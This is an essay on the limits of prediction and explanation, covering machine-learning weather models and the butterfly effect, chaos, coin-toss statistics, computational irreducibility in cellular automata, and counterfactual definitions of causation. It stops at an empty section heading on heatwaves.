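The usual estimate is that weather can be forecast about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the global atmosphere. Later estimates are somewhat longer. A 2019 study found that cutting current measurement errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In experiments that compare nearly identical runs of detailed models, errors level off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging over many runs, which cancels some random error, extends forecast skill to about 23 days. These figures use different definitions of a useful forecast, so they don't contradict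 one another.

Selz and Craig describe how tiny errors limit weather forecasts. A tiny error grows fastest in thunderstorms and heavy rain, where it makes two forecasts of the clouds completely different within 6 to 12 hours. Waves and outflowing air then spread it to larger scales, and after about two weeks it affects even the planetary circulation. Today's forecasts start with errors too large for the early stages to matter. These larger errors double in about a day, so reducing them tenfold would extend forecasts by roughly three days. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect takes over when errors fall to about a tenth of their present size, after which further reductions extend forecasts by less and less.

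Neural networks such as Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast contain no equations of motion, yet they match or beat the best physics-based models on many standard measures. Their developers trained them on about 40 years of reconstructed global weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours or a day later. For longer forecasts, each output is used as the next input.

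Selz (2023) tested whether Pangu-Weather showed the butterfly effect. The experiment used an ensemble of five runs whose starting states differed by a thousandth of the usual measurement uncertainty. The spread between the runs shows how fast errors grow. In ICON, a physics-based model, the spread in the winds grew very rapidly within hours. In Pangu-Weather it grew by a factor of only 3.1 in three days, which left it about five orders of magnitude smaller than in ICON. Taken at face value, the Pangu-Weather result would mean that the weather has no limit of predictability.

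In their later study, Selz and Craig compared six machine-learning models with ICON, where the spread grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. Neither Pangu-Weather nor the much larger Aurora network showed fast early growth. GraphCast and some others did, but their errors did not cluster where rain was falling, although they should have. In two models, the fast growth disappeared when the researchers ran the same program on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. They concluded that this growth came from numerical noise, which can also make a language model's answers diverge.

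*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four models that use random noise to produce ensembles. The models correctly showed errors moving to larger scales over time, but failed to reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales. These three studies are less independent than they appear, because all of them started their forecasts on 26 June 2021, a date with strong storms over North America. The computing time needed for detailed physics runs partly explains this overlap. The five ICON runs in the 2023 study took 1.3 million processor-core hours, against 16 for Pangu-Weather.

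Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, offer an explanation that does not depend on one date. They argue that training data leave out the small, fast motions through which errors grow. They tested this in a simplified system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones, training 12 networks of the same design on data with different amounts of detail. The networks trained on the full data reproduced fast error growth, but they forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than those trained on the coarsest data. Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. In the version that steps forward a day at a time, errors grew slowly and forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days. When the one-hour version was run continuously, errors grew much as in the butterfly effect, but forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days.

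Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the one-hour version shows the real butterfly effect, since even its training data omit most small-scale motion. It also produces too much variation at the smallest scales. But their result explains how a network can forecast well and still be a poor guide to the limits of forecasting. The network learns the average effect of small motions on large ones without representing the small motions themselves. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from year-long runs of nine models, in which the stable models removed noise that the researchers had added to their inputs.

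### Finding a better start in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to test whether some starting state would have given a good forecast well beyond two weeks. For 732 starting times, two on each day of 2020, they ran a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere and compared it with what later happened. They then calculated how small changes to the starting state would reduce the error, made those changes and repeated the procedure many times. The adjusted starting states cut the ten-day error by 86% on average and improved all 732 forecasts. For a subset of 61 dates, they fitted the starting states to 32 days of weather and used more precise arithmetic. Those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and retained some detectable skill to day 33.

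This method cannot be used to forecast, because it requires data on the very weather being predicted. Vonich and Hakim presented the result as proof that some starting states allow skilful forecasts a month ahead, and suggested that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly. However, the adjusted starting states reduced GraphCast's error at day four by 62%, but reduced the error of another model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%. Some of the adjustments had evidently compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

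In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast's weights instead of the recorded start. Over 36 dates, this reduced the ten-day error by 76%, compared with 79% for changing only the start and 80% for changing both. Correcting the weights separately for each day reduced it by 87%. They also tested changing only the start and accepting a change only if it improved Pangu-Weather's forecast too. This restriction lowered the improvement in GraphCast from 79% to 31% but raised it in Pangu-Weather from 14% to 21%. Vonich and Hakim now doubt that their earlier 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit, because they can't tell real corrections from overfitting.

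In Scheall's terms, a wrong starting state is a data problem and a faulty model is a theory problem. The follow-up shows that even a close fit to a month of known weather may not reveal which problem made a forecast fail. The same difficulty arises in explaining a single storm by finding a starting state that leads to it, because a different starting state in a slightly different model may also lead to that storm.

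Calculating backwards from the outcome does not avoid the problem. Friction and mixing smooth out differences in the atmosphere, so a backward calculation has to magnify them again, which makes small errors in the final state grow explosively. Hassanzadeh and colleagues show that physics-based calculations run backwards fail quickly for this reason. They also trained neural networks to predict earlier weather from later weather. One of these was useful up to 6.5 days into the past, while its forward counterpart was useful up to 9.1 days into the future. Investigators of a real storm usually have observations from the days before it, so they seldom depend on backward calculation alone.

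### Why patterns survive

A chaotic sequence can have predictable statistics even when we can't predict its individual values. In the logistic map, about 20% of the values in a long sequence are below 0.1, but only about 6% are between 0.45 and 0.55. Almost every starting value gives these proportions, so we can predict them without knowing the sequence's current value. The proportions depend on the rule. If we change the 4 in it to 3.2, the map is no longer chaotic, and almost every sequence settles into alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80.

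Lorenz's three equations have similar regularities. Every path from a wide range of starting points eventually stays close to the same set of states, called an attractor. Two paths may be far apart on it at any moment, but over a long period they spend the same share of time in each region. Werndl notes that mathematicians have proved this for Lorenz's values of σ, r and b. A picture of the attractor is therefore a pattern prediction in Hayek's sense.

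Climate is related to weather in roughly the same way. It consists of statistics, such as the average July temperature in Vienna and how often it snows there in April. Nobody can predict a year ahead whether it will rain in Vienna on 14 July, but that month will almost certainly be warmer than January. Changes in sunlight or greenhouse gases can shift these statistics, so scientists study the effect of warming on a single heatwave by comparing how likely such an event would be with and without the warming.

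Coin tosses also have stable statistics, though they are not chaotic. Suppose a coin leaves the hand at 2.4 metres per second, spinning 40 times a second, and someone catches it at the height where it started. It stays up for about 0.49 seconds and turns about 19.6 times. Spinning just one turn per second faster would add about half a turn and reverse the result. No ordinary person can control a toss that closely, even though the effect of an error in the spin grows only in proportion to the flight time, much more slowly than in a chaotic system.

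The method of arbitrary functions, which Henri Poincaré applied to roulette, explains why heads and tails come up about equally often. A curve can show how likely a person is to give the coin each rate of spin. The area under it can be divided into strips about one turn per second wide, which lead alternately to heads and tails. If the person's spins are spread smoothly over many strips, neighbouring strips have nearly the same area, so heads and tails each get about half the total area. The exact shape of the curve hardly matters, which is why it can be "arbitrary". This also helps make sense of Emery's suggestion that a coin can have a real chance of landing heads in a deterministic world.

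Real coins also wobble. Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery showed in 2007 that a tossed coin's axis of rotation usually shifts in flight, so the coin spends slightly more time with its original side up. They estimated that it should land on that side about 51% of the time. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues recorded 350,757 flips for *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (2023), and the coins landed on their original side about 50.8% of the time. With that many flips of an unbiased coin, chance would seldom move the share more than 0.2 percentage points from 50%, so the bias is well established, but it is almost no help in predicting a single toss. Yet every part of a toss can be calculated, and Diaconis's group built a machine that tossed a coin so consistently that it always landed the same way up.

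### What kind of unpredictability is new?

Mathematicians define chaos as a property of deterministic systems, so it can't be evidence against determinism. But finding chaos in a good model of the weather doesn't prove that the weather itself is deterministic. If chance enters at the scale of atoms, sensitive dependence could magnify it enough to make a storm's location a matter of chance. There would then be no reason why the storm occurred there rather than elsewhere, as Railton and Lewis held for radioactive decay.

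Forecasters struggled with growing errors long before chaos theory, so Werndl asks what chaos adds. She rejects several earlier answers, including the rapid growth of errors. Repeated doubling shows why growth is not enough. If a number starts near 5, then after 50 doublings the error is enormous, but the result is still near 5 × 2⁵⁰, and we would have expected a quite different result from a number near 7. Her own answer is that in a chaotic system, everything that happened sufficiently long ago is approximately irrelevant to the probability of a later event. If B describes the starting state to some limited precision and A describes the state n steps later, then

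P(A after n steps | B at the start) → P(A) as n increases.

Mathematicians call this property mixing, and the logistic map shows it exactly. If the starting value is written as x = sin²(πθ), with θ between 0 and 1/2, each step of the map doubles θ. Doubling moves the binary digits of θ one place to the left, and any whole-number part can be dropped. After n steps, x is above one half if digits n + 1 and n + 2 of the original θ differ, and below it if they are the same. Whether x is above one half after 50 steps therefore depends on digits 51 and 52. If someone knows only the first 40 digits, the chance that it is above one half is 50%, the same as for someone who knows nothing about the starting value.

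Werndl's claim concerns descriptions of limited precision. The exact starting state still fixes everything that follows, so distant events can be causes even if they have no value as evidence. Lorenz argued similarly in a 1972 talk that if a flap of a butterfly's wings could help cause a tornado, it could equally well help prevent one, and that small disturbances do not change how often tornadoes occur overall. On Salmon's relevance model, a flap a month before a tornado does not help explain it, because the flap does not change the tornado's probability. On Lewis's account, the flap may belong to the tornado's causal history, but so do countless other flaps, footsteps and passing cars, so citing one of them tells someone who asks what caused the tornado almost nothing.

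### Is there an explanation beyond the details?

In *The Devil in the Details* (2002), the philosopher Robert Batterman distinguishes why one instance of a pattern occurred from why the pattern occurs in general. One of his examples is a thin upright strut buckling under a load. Engineers can use a strut's stiffness, length and cross-section to calculate the load at which it will buckle. The calculation explains the general behaviour because it shows that almost nothing else about a strut matters. But whether a particular strut buckles to the left or the right may depend on a tiny flaw or a stray knock. A complete history of the strut's molecules would include that cause, but Batterman argues that it would not explain why struts of all kinds buckle in the same way.

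His argument is convincing as an account of patterns, and it corrects Railton's picture of the ideal explanatory text, where more detail always seems to bring us closer to a full explanation. It is much less useful for a single chaotic outcome, because an explanation that works by showing that the details don't matter can't apply where the details decide the result. We can explain why 20% of the values in the logistic map are below 0.1, but that doesn't explain why the fiftieth value was one of them.

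Such an outcome can still have a short explanation. Suppose the value after 50 steps is above one half. It is above rather than below because digits 51 and 52 of θ differ, and no other digit affects which side it falls on. This explanation is useless for prediction, since nobody could measure those digits in a physical system. We can give it because a formula gives the fiftieth value directly from the starting value. No one has such a formula for the weather, so to find the detail that sent a storm over one village, an investigator would have to follow the whole process with better data than anyone collects.

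## Can the outcome of a fully known process be worked out without running it?

Chaos makes a storm hard to forecast because nobody can measure the air precisely enough. A process can also be hard to predict even when we know its rule and starting state exactly, because working out the result takes so many steps. Stephen Wolfram's *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985) introduced the term computational irreducibility for processes whose outcome nobody can find with substantially less work than running them. The logistic map is chaotic, yet a formula gives its fiftieth value directly, so a chaotic process is not necessarily computationally irreducible.

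### Rule 30 and Rule 158

Wolfram's standard examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black (1) or white (0) cells that all update at once at each step. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in 2³ = 8 ways, and a rule fixes the next colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbers each rule by listing its results for the patterns from 111 down to 000 and reading them as a binary number.

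Rule 30 is 00011110 in binary. In words, if a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both white, the cell copies its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite colour to its left-hand neighbour. If row 0 contains a single black cell, that cell stays black because its left-hand neighbour is white. The white cell to its right copies it and turns black. The white cell to its left has white on its left and black on its right, so it turns black too. Row 1 is therefore 111. In row 2 the middle cell turns white, because it and both its neighbours were black.

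Rule 158 is 10011110, which differs from Rule 30 in one entry: three black cells give a black cell instead of a white one. From the same start, the two rules produce these rows:

| Row | Rule 30 | Rule 158 |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 11001 | 11101 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1110011 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 111011101 |
| 5 | 11011110111 | 11100110011 |

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, point out that Rule 158 has a shortcut. In every even-numbered row after row 0, each fourth cell from the left is white and the rest are black. The centre cell of row 1,000 is the 1,001st from the left, and 1,001 is not a multiple of four, so the cell is black. Nobody knows a formula like this for Rule 30. To find row 1,000, a computer fills in all the rows before it. Row k has 2k + 1 cells, so the computer works out about a million cells, or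 roughly n² for row n.

A laptop can run many such processes in a moment, so their outcomes aren't unpredictable in the everyday sense. A fast computer can go through the same steps as a slow process and finish first, which is how forecasters predict tomorrow's weather. A program can also use a stored table to advance the process several steps at a time. Irreducibility, the idea that a process has no shortcut to its outcome, therefore has to concern how the work grows with the number of steps, and definitions of it ignore constant-factor speedups.

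### Wolfram's thesis

Wolfram suggested that irreducibility is common in nature and that shortcuts "may well be the exception rather than the rule". He reasoned that a shortcut requires a more sophisticated calculation than any the physical system itself can do. A universal computer can carry out any computation, given the right program. If no physical device can do more than a universal computer, and a natural system can itself act as one, then no shortcut can work for that system in general. The first condition is an assumption that Wolfram thought would hold if matter contains a limited density of information and transmits it at a limited speed.

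Theorists had designed universal computers from several kinds of physical system, including networks of chemical reactions and gases of hard spheres bouncing off obstacles. Wolfram admitted that these designs were "arcane", and that irreducible behaviour would be rare if it occurred only there. His main evidence that it is common is that scientists study many systems only by simulation because they know few shortcuts, but undiscovered shortcuts may exist. He developed the idea in his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002), but Zwirn and Delahaye still describe it as a conjecture.

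### What mathematicians have proved

In the best-known proof, published in 2004, Matthew Cook showed that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row. Small patterns travel along the row and collide, and Cook's construction uses them to carry and process information.

Because Rule 110 is universal, the halting problem limits what can be predicted about it. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose there were such a program, H. One could then write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if H predicted that it would run forever, so H would be wrong. Since Rule 110 can simulate every program, no general method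 can determine what will eventually happen from every starting row.

In 1990 Cristopher Moore extended this to motion in continuous space by showing that a particle moving under suitable forces in three dimensions can imitate any computer. Even someone who knew the particle's exact starting state would have no general method for answering questions about its long-term path. Moore's result is stronger than ordinary chaos in this respect, but his construction stores information in the endless digits of the particle's position, which the slightest noise would corrupt.

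These theorems have limited bearing on single outcomes. They concern what happens over unlimited time, whereas anyone can find row 1,000 by running 1,000 steps. They also rule out only a method that works for every starting state, and some states are easy to predict, such as an all-white row under Rule 110, which stays white. For a finite system, the problem can always be solved in principle, because the sequence of rows must eventually repeat. But a row of 300 cells has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so reaching a repeat could take too long to be practical.

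A related theorem by Zwirn and Delahaye shows that any method for finding the state of a universal machine at a given step takes nearly as long as running the machine for some inputs. This is because some computations cannot be sped up much, and a universal machine can run them. The theorem leaves open whether a particular start, such as a single black cell, has its own shortcut. No one has a general proof of any of this for natural systems such as storms or brains.

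### A definition without a proven example

Proving that Rule 30 is irreducible first requires an exact definition of irreducibility. A definition that required every method to go through exactly the same rows would be too strict. A program could work out each row in reversed colours and switch the colours back at the end. It would never produce the original rows on the way, but it would take about as much work as running the rule itself.

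Zwirn and Delahaye therefore allow for near copies. Let T(n) be the time the fastest step-by-step program takes to reach state n. They call a process irreducible if every program that can compute state n, for all n, must produce along the way a series of data r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, from which one fixed program can recover the earlier states in order. Each recovery must take negligible time compared with T(n)/n, the average time per step.

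They then prove that no program can beat step-by-step calculation of such a process by more than a constant factor. Any program that gives state n can be turned into a step-by-step program by pausing it whenever it produces the data for an earlier state, recovering that state, and letting it continue. The roughly n recoveries together take a negligible share of T(n), so the new program takes almost the same time as the original. Since no step-by-step program is faster than T(n), the original can't be much faster either.

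No function has been proven to meet the definition. Zwirn and Delahaye list Rule 30 and Rule 110 only as candidates, and Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, still considered the existence of irreducible functions an open problem. Zwirn and Delahaye also listed the nth prime number, but this candidate appears to fail. Mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century how to count the primes below a given number without listing them all, and modern versions of the method find the nth prime with far less work than a list requires. The primes look as irregular as the rows of Rule 30, so an irregular appearance is a poor reason to conclude that no shortcut exists.

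Zwirn's *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites work by Reisinger and colleagues suggesting that irreducibility depends on how we represent the problem.

A process can even become predictable without running every step partway through. Langton's ant is an imaginary ant that walks on a grid of black and white squares, turning one way on black and the other way on white, and changing the colour of each square as it leaves. On an all-white grid it wanders with no visible order for about 10,000 steps. It then repeats a 104-step pattern that moves it in a straight line forever, so simple arithmetic gives its position at any later step.

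The definition applies to a process and all its states, so no single outcome can be irreducible in this sense. Zwirn and Delahaye note that the fastest program for producing one fixed result is always one that prints it. That program is no use to someone who doesn't yet have the result, but it means that "the colour of this cell is irreducible" can only be a loose way of saying that nobody has a general method for working out the colour of such cells that is faster than running the rule.

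### Predicting a coarser picture

People who study a gas or a traffic jam seldom want to know the state of every part. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested whether automata become more predictable when one describes them less finely. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and looked for a way, P, of turning each block into a single coarse cell. P works if there is a second automaton, B, that keeps pace with the original one, A. Running A for N steps and then applying P must give the same result as applying P first and then running B for one step. For any three neighbouring blocks x₁, x₂ and x₃, this means

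P(Aᴺ(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = B(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃)),

where Aᴺ gives the middle block after N steps of A.

The cellular automaton Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and treated each block as one coarse cell, black only if all three cells were black. The coarse cells follow Rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black, so a solid black region loses one coarse cell at each end per coarse step. A region 31 blocks wide with a coarse white cell on either side will be gone after 16 coarse steps, or 48 steps of Rule 146, whatever the rest of the row looks like.

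They found a coarse version of this kind for 240 of the 256 rules, including Rule 110. They call Rule 110 irreducible because it is universal, a looser standard than Zwirn and Delahaye's, and they present its coarse version as evidence that an irreducible process can be predictable on a larger scale. But that coarse version is trivial. Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so if a coarse cell is black only where that sequence appears, every coarse cell is white after the start.

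A better example in Israeli and Goldenfeld's *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* is a universal automaton with 14 colours that Albert and Culik designed. Its coarse version has four colours and never changes. It shows where three kinds of lasting structure lie and omits everything more complicated. However, Albert and Culik left part of the rule table blank, and Israeli and Goldenfeld obtained this result by filling the blanks with a rule that leaves the cell unchanged.

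Israeli and Goldenfeld found no coarse version of 16 rules, including Rule 30. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched for coarse versions among the 256 rules, using blocks of up to seven cells. The earlier method of trying every possibility would have taken about 10²⁷ years at that size, even at a thousandth of a second per attempt. Their program could run on a laptop because it abandoned a possibility as soon as part of it failed, but it found no coarse version of the same 16 rules. Nobody has proved that larger blocks would fail too, and Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they failed because of limited computing power.

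This is good evidence that patterns can be predictable when details are not, and it gives Hayek's pattern predictions an exact form. It helps much less with particular outcomes, because the coarse rule is simpler only where it discards information that matters to the details. In Rule 146, changing one cell inside a mixed block can alter the fine pattern over an ever wider area without altering a single coarse cell. The coarse rule can therefore explain why this black region disappeared, which is a coarse fact about one case, but not why the cell at a given place turned black. Israeli and Goldenfeld make the same point about a chaotic system with two attractors, where a coarse description may be enough to predict which attractor the system will circle but not the path it will take.

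### Short descriptions and long calculations

It is tempting to conclude that a process with no shortcut must have no short description. These are separate properties. The description length of an object, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that reproduces it:

K(s) = min{length of p : U(p) = s},

where U is a universal computer, p is a program for it and s is the object, written as a string of bits. Choosing a different computer changes K by no more than a fixed amount. A thousand repetitions of "01" have a short description, as this sentence shows. Most strings do not, because there are too few short programs to go round. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. There is also no general method for finding K, so in practice a short program proves only that K is no larger than that program's length.

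How briefly a pattern can be described is different from how quickly any part of it can be worked out. The first thousand rows of Rule 30 contain about a million cells, and a program of a few lines can reproduce them all from the eight entries of the rule, the starting cell and the number of rows. But there is no known shortcut to the last row. With a table of a million random coin tosses, almost certainly no program much shorter than the table can reproduce it, yet anyone can find the result of toss 700,000 by looking it up.

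Zwirn and Delahaye considered defining irreducibility by description length and rejected the idea. One of their counterexamples is an automaton that adds a black cell to each end of the row at every step. The description of row n tends to get longer because it has to include the number n, but anyone can write down the row without working out the earlier ones. Yes-or-no outcomes are a further problem, because the colour of one cell takes a single bit to state even if it takes a year to compute.

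The physicist Charles Bennett's "logical depth" comes closer, since it measures how long the shortest program takes to run. The million coin tosses have little depth because their program only has to print them. Zwirn and Delahaye rejected this definition too. Depth is measured for one state at a time, and each state might have its own quick program even if no single quick program could produce them all.

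### Does a simulation explain the outcome?

The philosopher Mark Bedau used the idea of a process without shortcuts to define weak emergence. Emergence is the appearance of large-scale properties that the parts do not have, and it is weak if one can derive those properties from facts about the parts, but only by simulation. *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* illustrates this mainly with John Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton that runs on a two-dimensional grid. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell survives only if it has two or three. One pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, expands rapidly and settles down after 1,103 steps. Bedau holds that the only way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run it.

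As with Rule 30, this is a claim about every possible method, so failing to find another method does not prove it. Simulation isn't quite enough either, because an observer still has to stop the program after step 1,103 and reason that what remains will never grow. "Only by simulation" therefore seems to be a matter of degree. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports a more basic objection from the philosopher Jessica Wilson and others, that the definition concerns what people can work out rather than what the world is like. Bedau intended it to be about the world. He can reply that an irrational number is one that nobody can write as a ratio of whole numbers, yet this is a fact about the number and not about anyone's ability.

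By Hempel's standard, a full simulation is a perfect explanation, because its premises, the rule and the starting row, logically imply the colour of every later cell. The log of the run is a rare example of Railton's ideal explanatory text that someone could print. For the centre cell of row 1,000, it would contain about half a million updates.

Zwirn and Delahaye set a higher standard. They think understanding a process requires being able to predict its final state from its initial one, or at least to anticipate it intuitively, so nobody could understand life if it arose through an irreducible process. Zwirn takes a weaker position in the later *Explaining Emergence*, where he argues that understanding consists partly in following the steps in one's head, and that the feeling of understanding fades when there are too many steps. A being that could follow thousands of steps at a glance might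 not find Langton's ant surprising.

This plausibly explains part of our dissatisfaction with a log. Another reason is that a log records everything that happened without showing what made the difference. An investigator can find that out by changing one starting cell, running the program again and comparing the results, but nobody can do this with a real storm.

Sometimes we can work out how a change to the starting conditions would alter the outcome without running the process again. Under Rule 30, a cell either copies its left-hand neighbour or takes the opposite colour, depending on its own colour and that of its right-hand neighbour. If those two colours stay the same, changing the left-hand neighbour always changes the cell's next colour. A change to one starting cell spreads to the right by at most one cell per step, so this condition always holds at its leading edge. We therefore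 know, without knowing the colour of the centre cell in row 1,000, that it would have been the opposite if the starting cell 1,000 places to the left of the centre had been black instead of white.

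## How can the causes of one event be established afterwards?

Nobody can rerun a storm, an illness or an election with one detail changed, as a programmer can rerun Rule 30. Each happens once, either with the supposed cause or without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Let u be a single case, such as a patient or a plot of land, t a treatment and c the alternative. If Y(u, t) is the result that u would have with the treatment and Y(u, c) the result it would have with the alternative, the effect of the treatment on that case is

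Y(u, t) − Y(u, c).

Nobody can observe both what happened and what would have happened otherwise. After a year on a new arithmetic course, a child gets one test score, and the score the same child would have got after the standard course remains unknown.

In everyday life, people identify the cause of an event by assuming that conditions would otherwise have stayed the same. Someone who flicks a switch and sees a lamp come on concludes that the switch lit it, because she assumes that the lamp would otherwise have stayed dark. If the lamp had been flickering all evening, she would be less sure. Laboratory scientists rely on similar assumptions, which careful work can make convincing but, as Holland points out, cannot prove. Statisticians instead give a treatment to some members of a population and not to others, and compare the averages. The average effect may be a poor guide to the effect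 on any one member. For example, a drug that saves one patient in ten and kills another one in ten has no average effect on survival.

Holland recommended that statisticians concentrate on the effects of causes rather than the causes of effects. Judges and accident investigators don't have that choice, because their inquiries start from an event that has already happened.

### When two causes would each have been enough

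The usual test, which lawyers call the but-for test, is whether the event would have happened without the supposed cause. The answer is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if something had been different. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes the but-for test as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, where one party sues another for harm.

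The but-for test fails when each of two causes would have been enough on its own. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, imagines that an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest and lightning also strikes a tree. Either alone would have burned the forest down, so the fire would still have happened without the other. By the but-for test, then, neither caused it.

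In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that applies the but-for test while holding some other facts fixed. In Halpern's 2015 version, an investigator may fix those facts only as they actually were. X is then a cause of Y under three conditions:

- X and Y both happened.
- There is a set of other facts, possibly empty, such that if they had stayed as they were and X had been different, Y would not have happened.
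- No smaller part of X meets these conditions by itself.

Halpern applies this to a story in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Both aim perfectly, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, yet she clearly broke it. The model has five variables, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: Suzy throws (ST), Billy throws (BT), Suzy's rock hits (SH), Billy's rock hits (BH) and the bottle shatters (BS). Three equations connect them:

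SH = ST
BH = BT × (1 − SH)
BS = max(SH, BH)

The equation for BH means that Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit. Both children throw, so Suzy's rock hits (SH = 1), Billy's does not (BH = 0) and the bottle shatters (BS = 1). If we change ST to 0, so that Suzy does not throw, and let everything else follow, BH becomes 1 and the bottle still shatters. But Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle, so we can hold BH at 0. If we then change ST to 0, the bottle does not shatter (BS = 0), so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because if we change BT to 0, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle shatters, whichever other facts we hold fixed.

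The simple model of the forest fire contains no such intermediate fact. On the 2015 definition, the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is only part of it. But if the model has separate variables for fires caused by the lightning alone, by the match alone and by both, the lightning and the match each become a cause. Halpern sees this as an advantage, because anyone who includes those variables presumably cares how the fire came about. He also admits he knows no convincing way to argue that any one definition is right.

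He also discusses an election that candidate A wins by 17 votes to 2. No single vote passes the but-for test. At least eight of A's voters would have had to switch to B to change the result, so on the 2015 definition every group of eight A voters is a cause. There are 24,310 such groups, and there is no reason to pick one over another. The best short explanation is that A was far more popular, which doesn't mention any particular voter.

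Researchers are still revising the definition. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several later versions, including one in which a cause is a necessary member of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome, and another that extends the idea to models that include chance. Every version requires a model of how the variables affect one another. Such a model is easy to build for two rocks and a bottle, but investigators of floods and illnesses usually have to rely on probabilities.

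### The probability that a cause was necessary

Pearl defined two probabilities of causation in 1999. The probability of necessity, PN, is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the supposed cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency, PS, is the probability that the outcome would have occurred with the cause, given that neither occurred. *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of someone who fires a gun in a seemingly deserted place and hits a person a kilometre away. PN is close to 1 because the victim would be unhurt without the shot, while PS is close to 0 because such a shot almost never hits anyone.

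Suppose that global warming has raised the yearly chance of a flood in some valley from p₀ = 1% to p₁ = 4%, and that the valley floods this year. Suppose also that the comparison is unconfounded, meaning that no other influence on flooding differs systematically between the two situations. Now imagine 10,000 possible versions of this year, each of which we could watch both with warming and without it. The valley would flood in 400 of them with warming and in 100 without. These totals don't settle how many versions flood both ways, as two extreme cases show:

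| Versions of the year | Warming never prevents a flood | No version floods both ways |
|:---|:---:|:---:|
| Flood both with and without warming | 100 | 0 |
| Flood only with warming | 300 | 400 |
| Flood only without warming | 0 | 100 |
| No flood either way | 9,600 | 9,500 |

If warming never prevents a flood, it was necessary for 300 of the 400 floods that happen with it, so PN = 0.75. Of the 9,900 versions that stay dry without warming, 300 flood with it, so PS = 300/9,900, or about 0.03. In general, under the same assumptions,

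PN = 1 − p₀/p₁
PS = (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀).

At the other extreme, warming prevents all 100 floods that would have happened without it, perhaps by shifting the rain to other days or places. All 400 floods that happen with warming are then due to it, so PN = 1 and PS is about 0.04. Since nobody can observe the same year both with and without warming, the two percentages alone only place PN between 0.75 and 1. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, first published in 2000, show that tightening such bounds requires further assumptions or data. According to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026), even incomplete knowledge of how the variables influence one another can help tighten them.

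Tian and Pearl use invented figures for a drug to show how much confounding can matter. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients who take the drug die, against 14 of every 1,000 who do not, so the formula gives a PN of 1 − 14/16, or 0.125. On the trial alone, the family of Mr A, who chose to take the drug and died, would seem to have a weak case. But among 2,000 patients who decide for themselves, 1,000 take the drug and 2 of them die, while 28 die among the 1,000 who avoid it. The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 patients would die if none took the drug. The deaths among those who avoided it already account for all 28, so nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, and the drug must have killed Mr A.

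The example shows that two kinds of data together can answer a question that neither could answer alone, but a small change in the numbers would remove the certainty. If the trial's death rate without the drug had been 15 per 1,000, then 30 of the 2,000 patients would have died without it, including two who chose it. Those two might be the same two who died after taking it, or two others whom the drug saved, so PN could be anything from 0 to 1. In a real trial with 1,000 patients in each group, a difference of one death could easily be chance.

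### From floods to heatwaves

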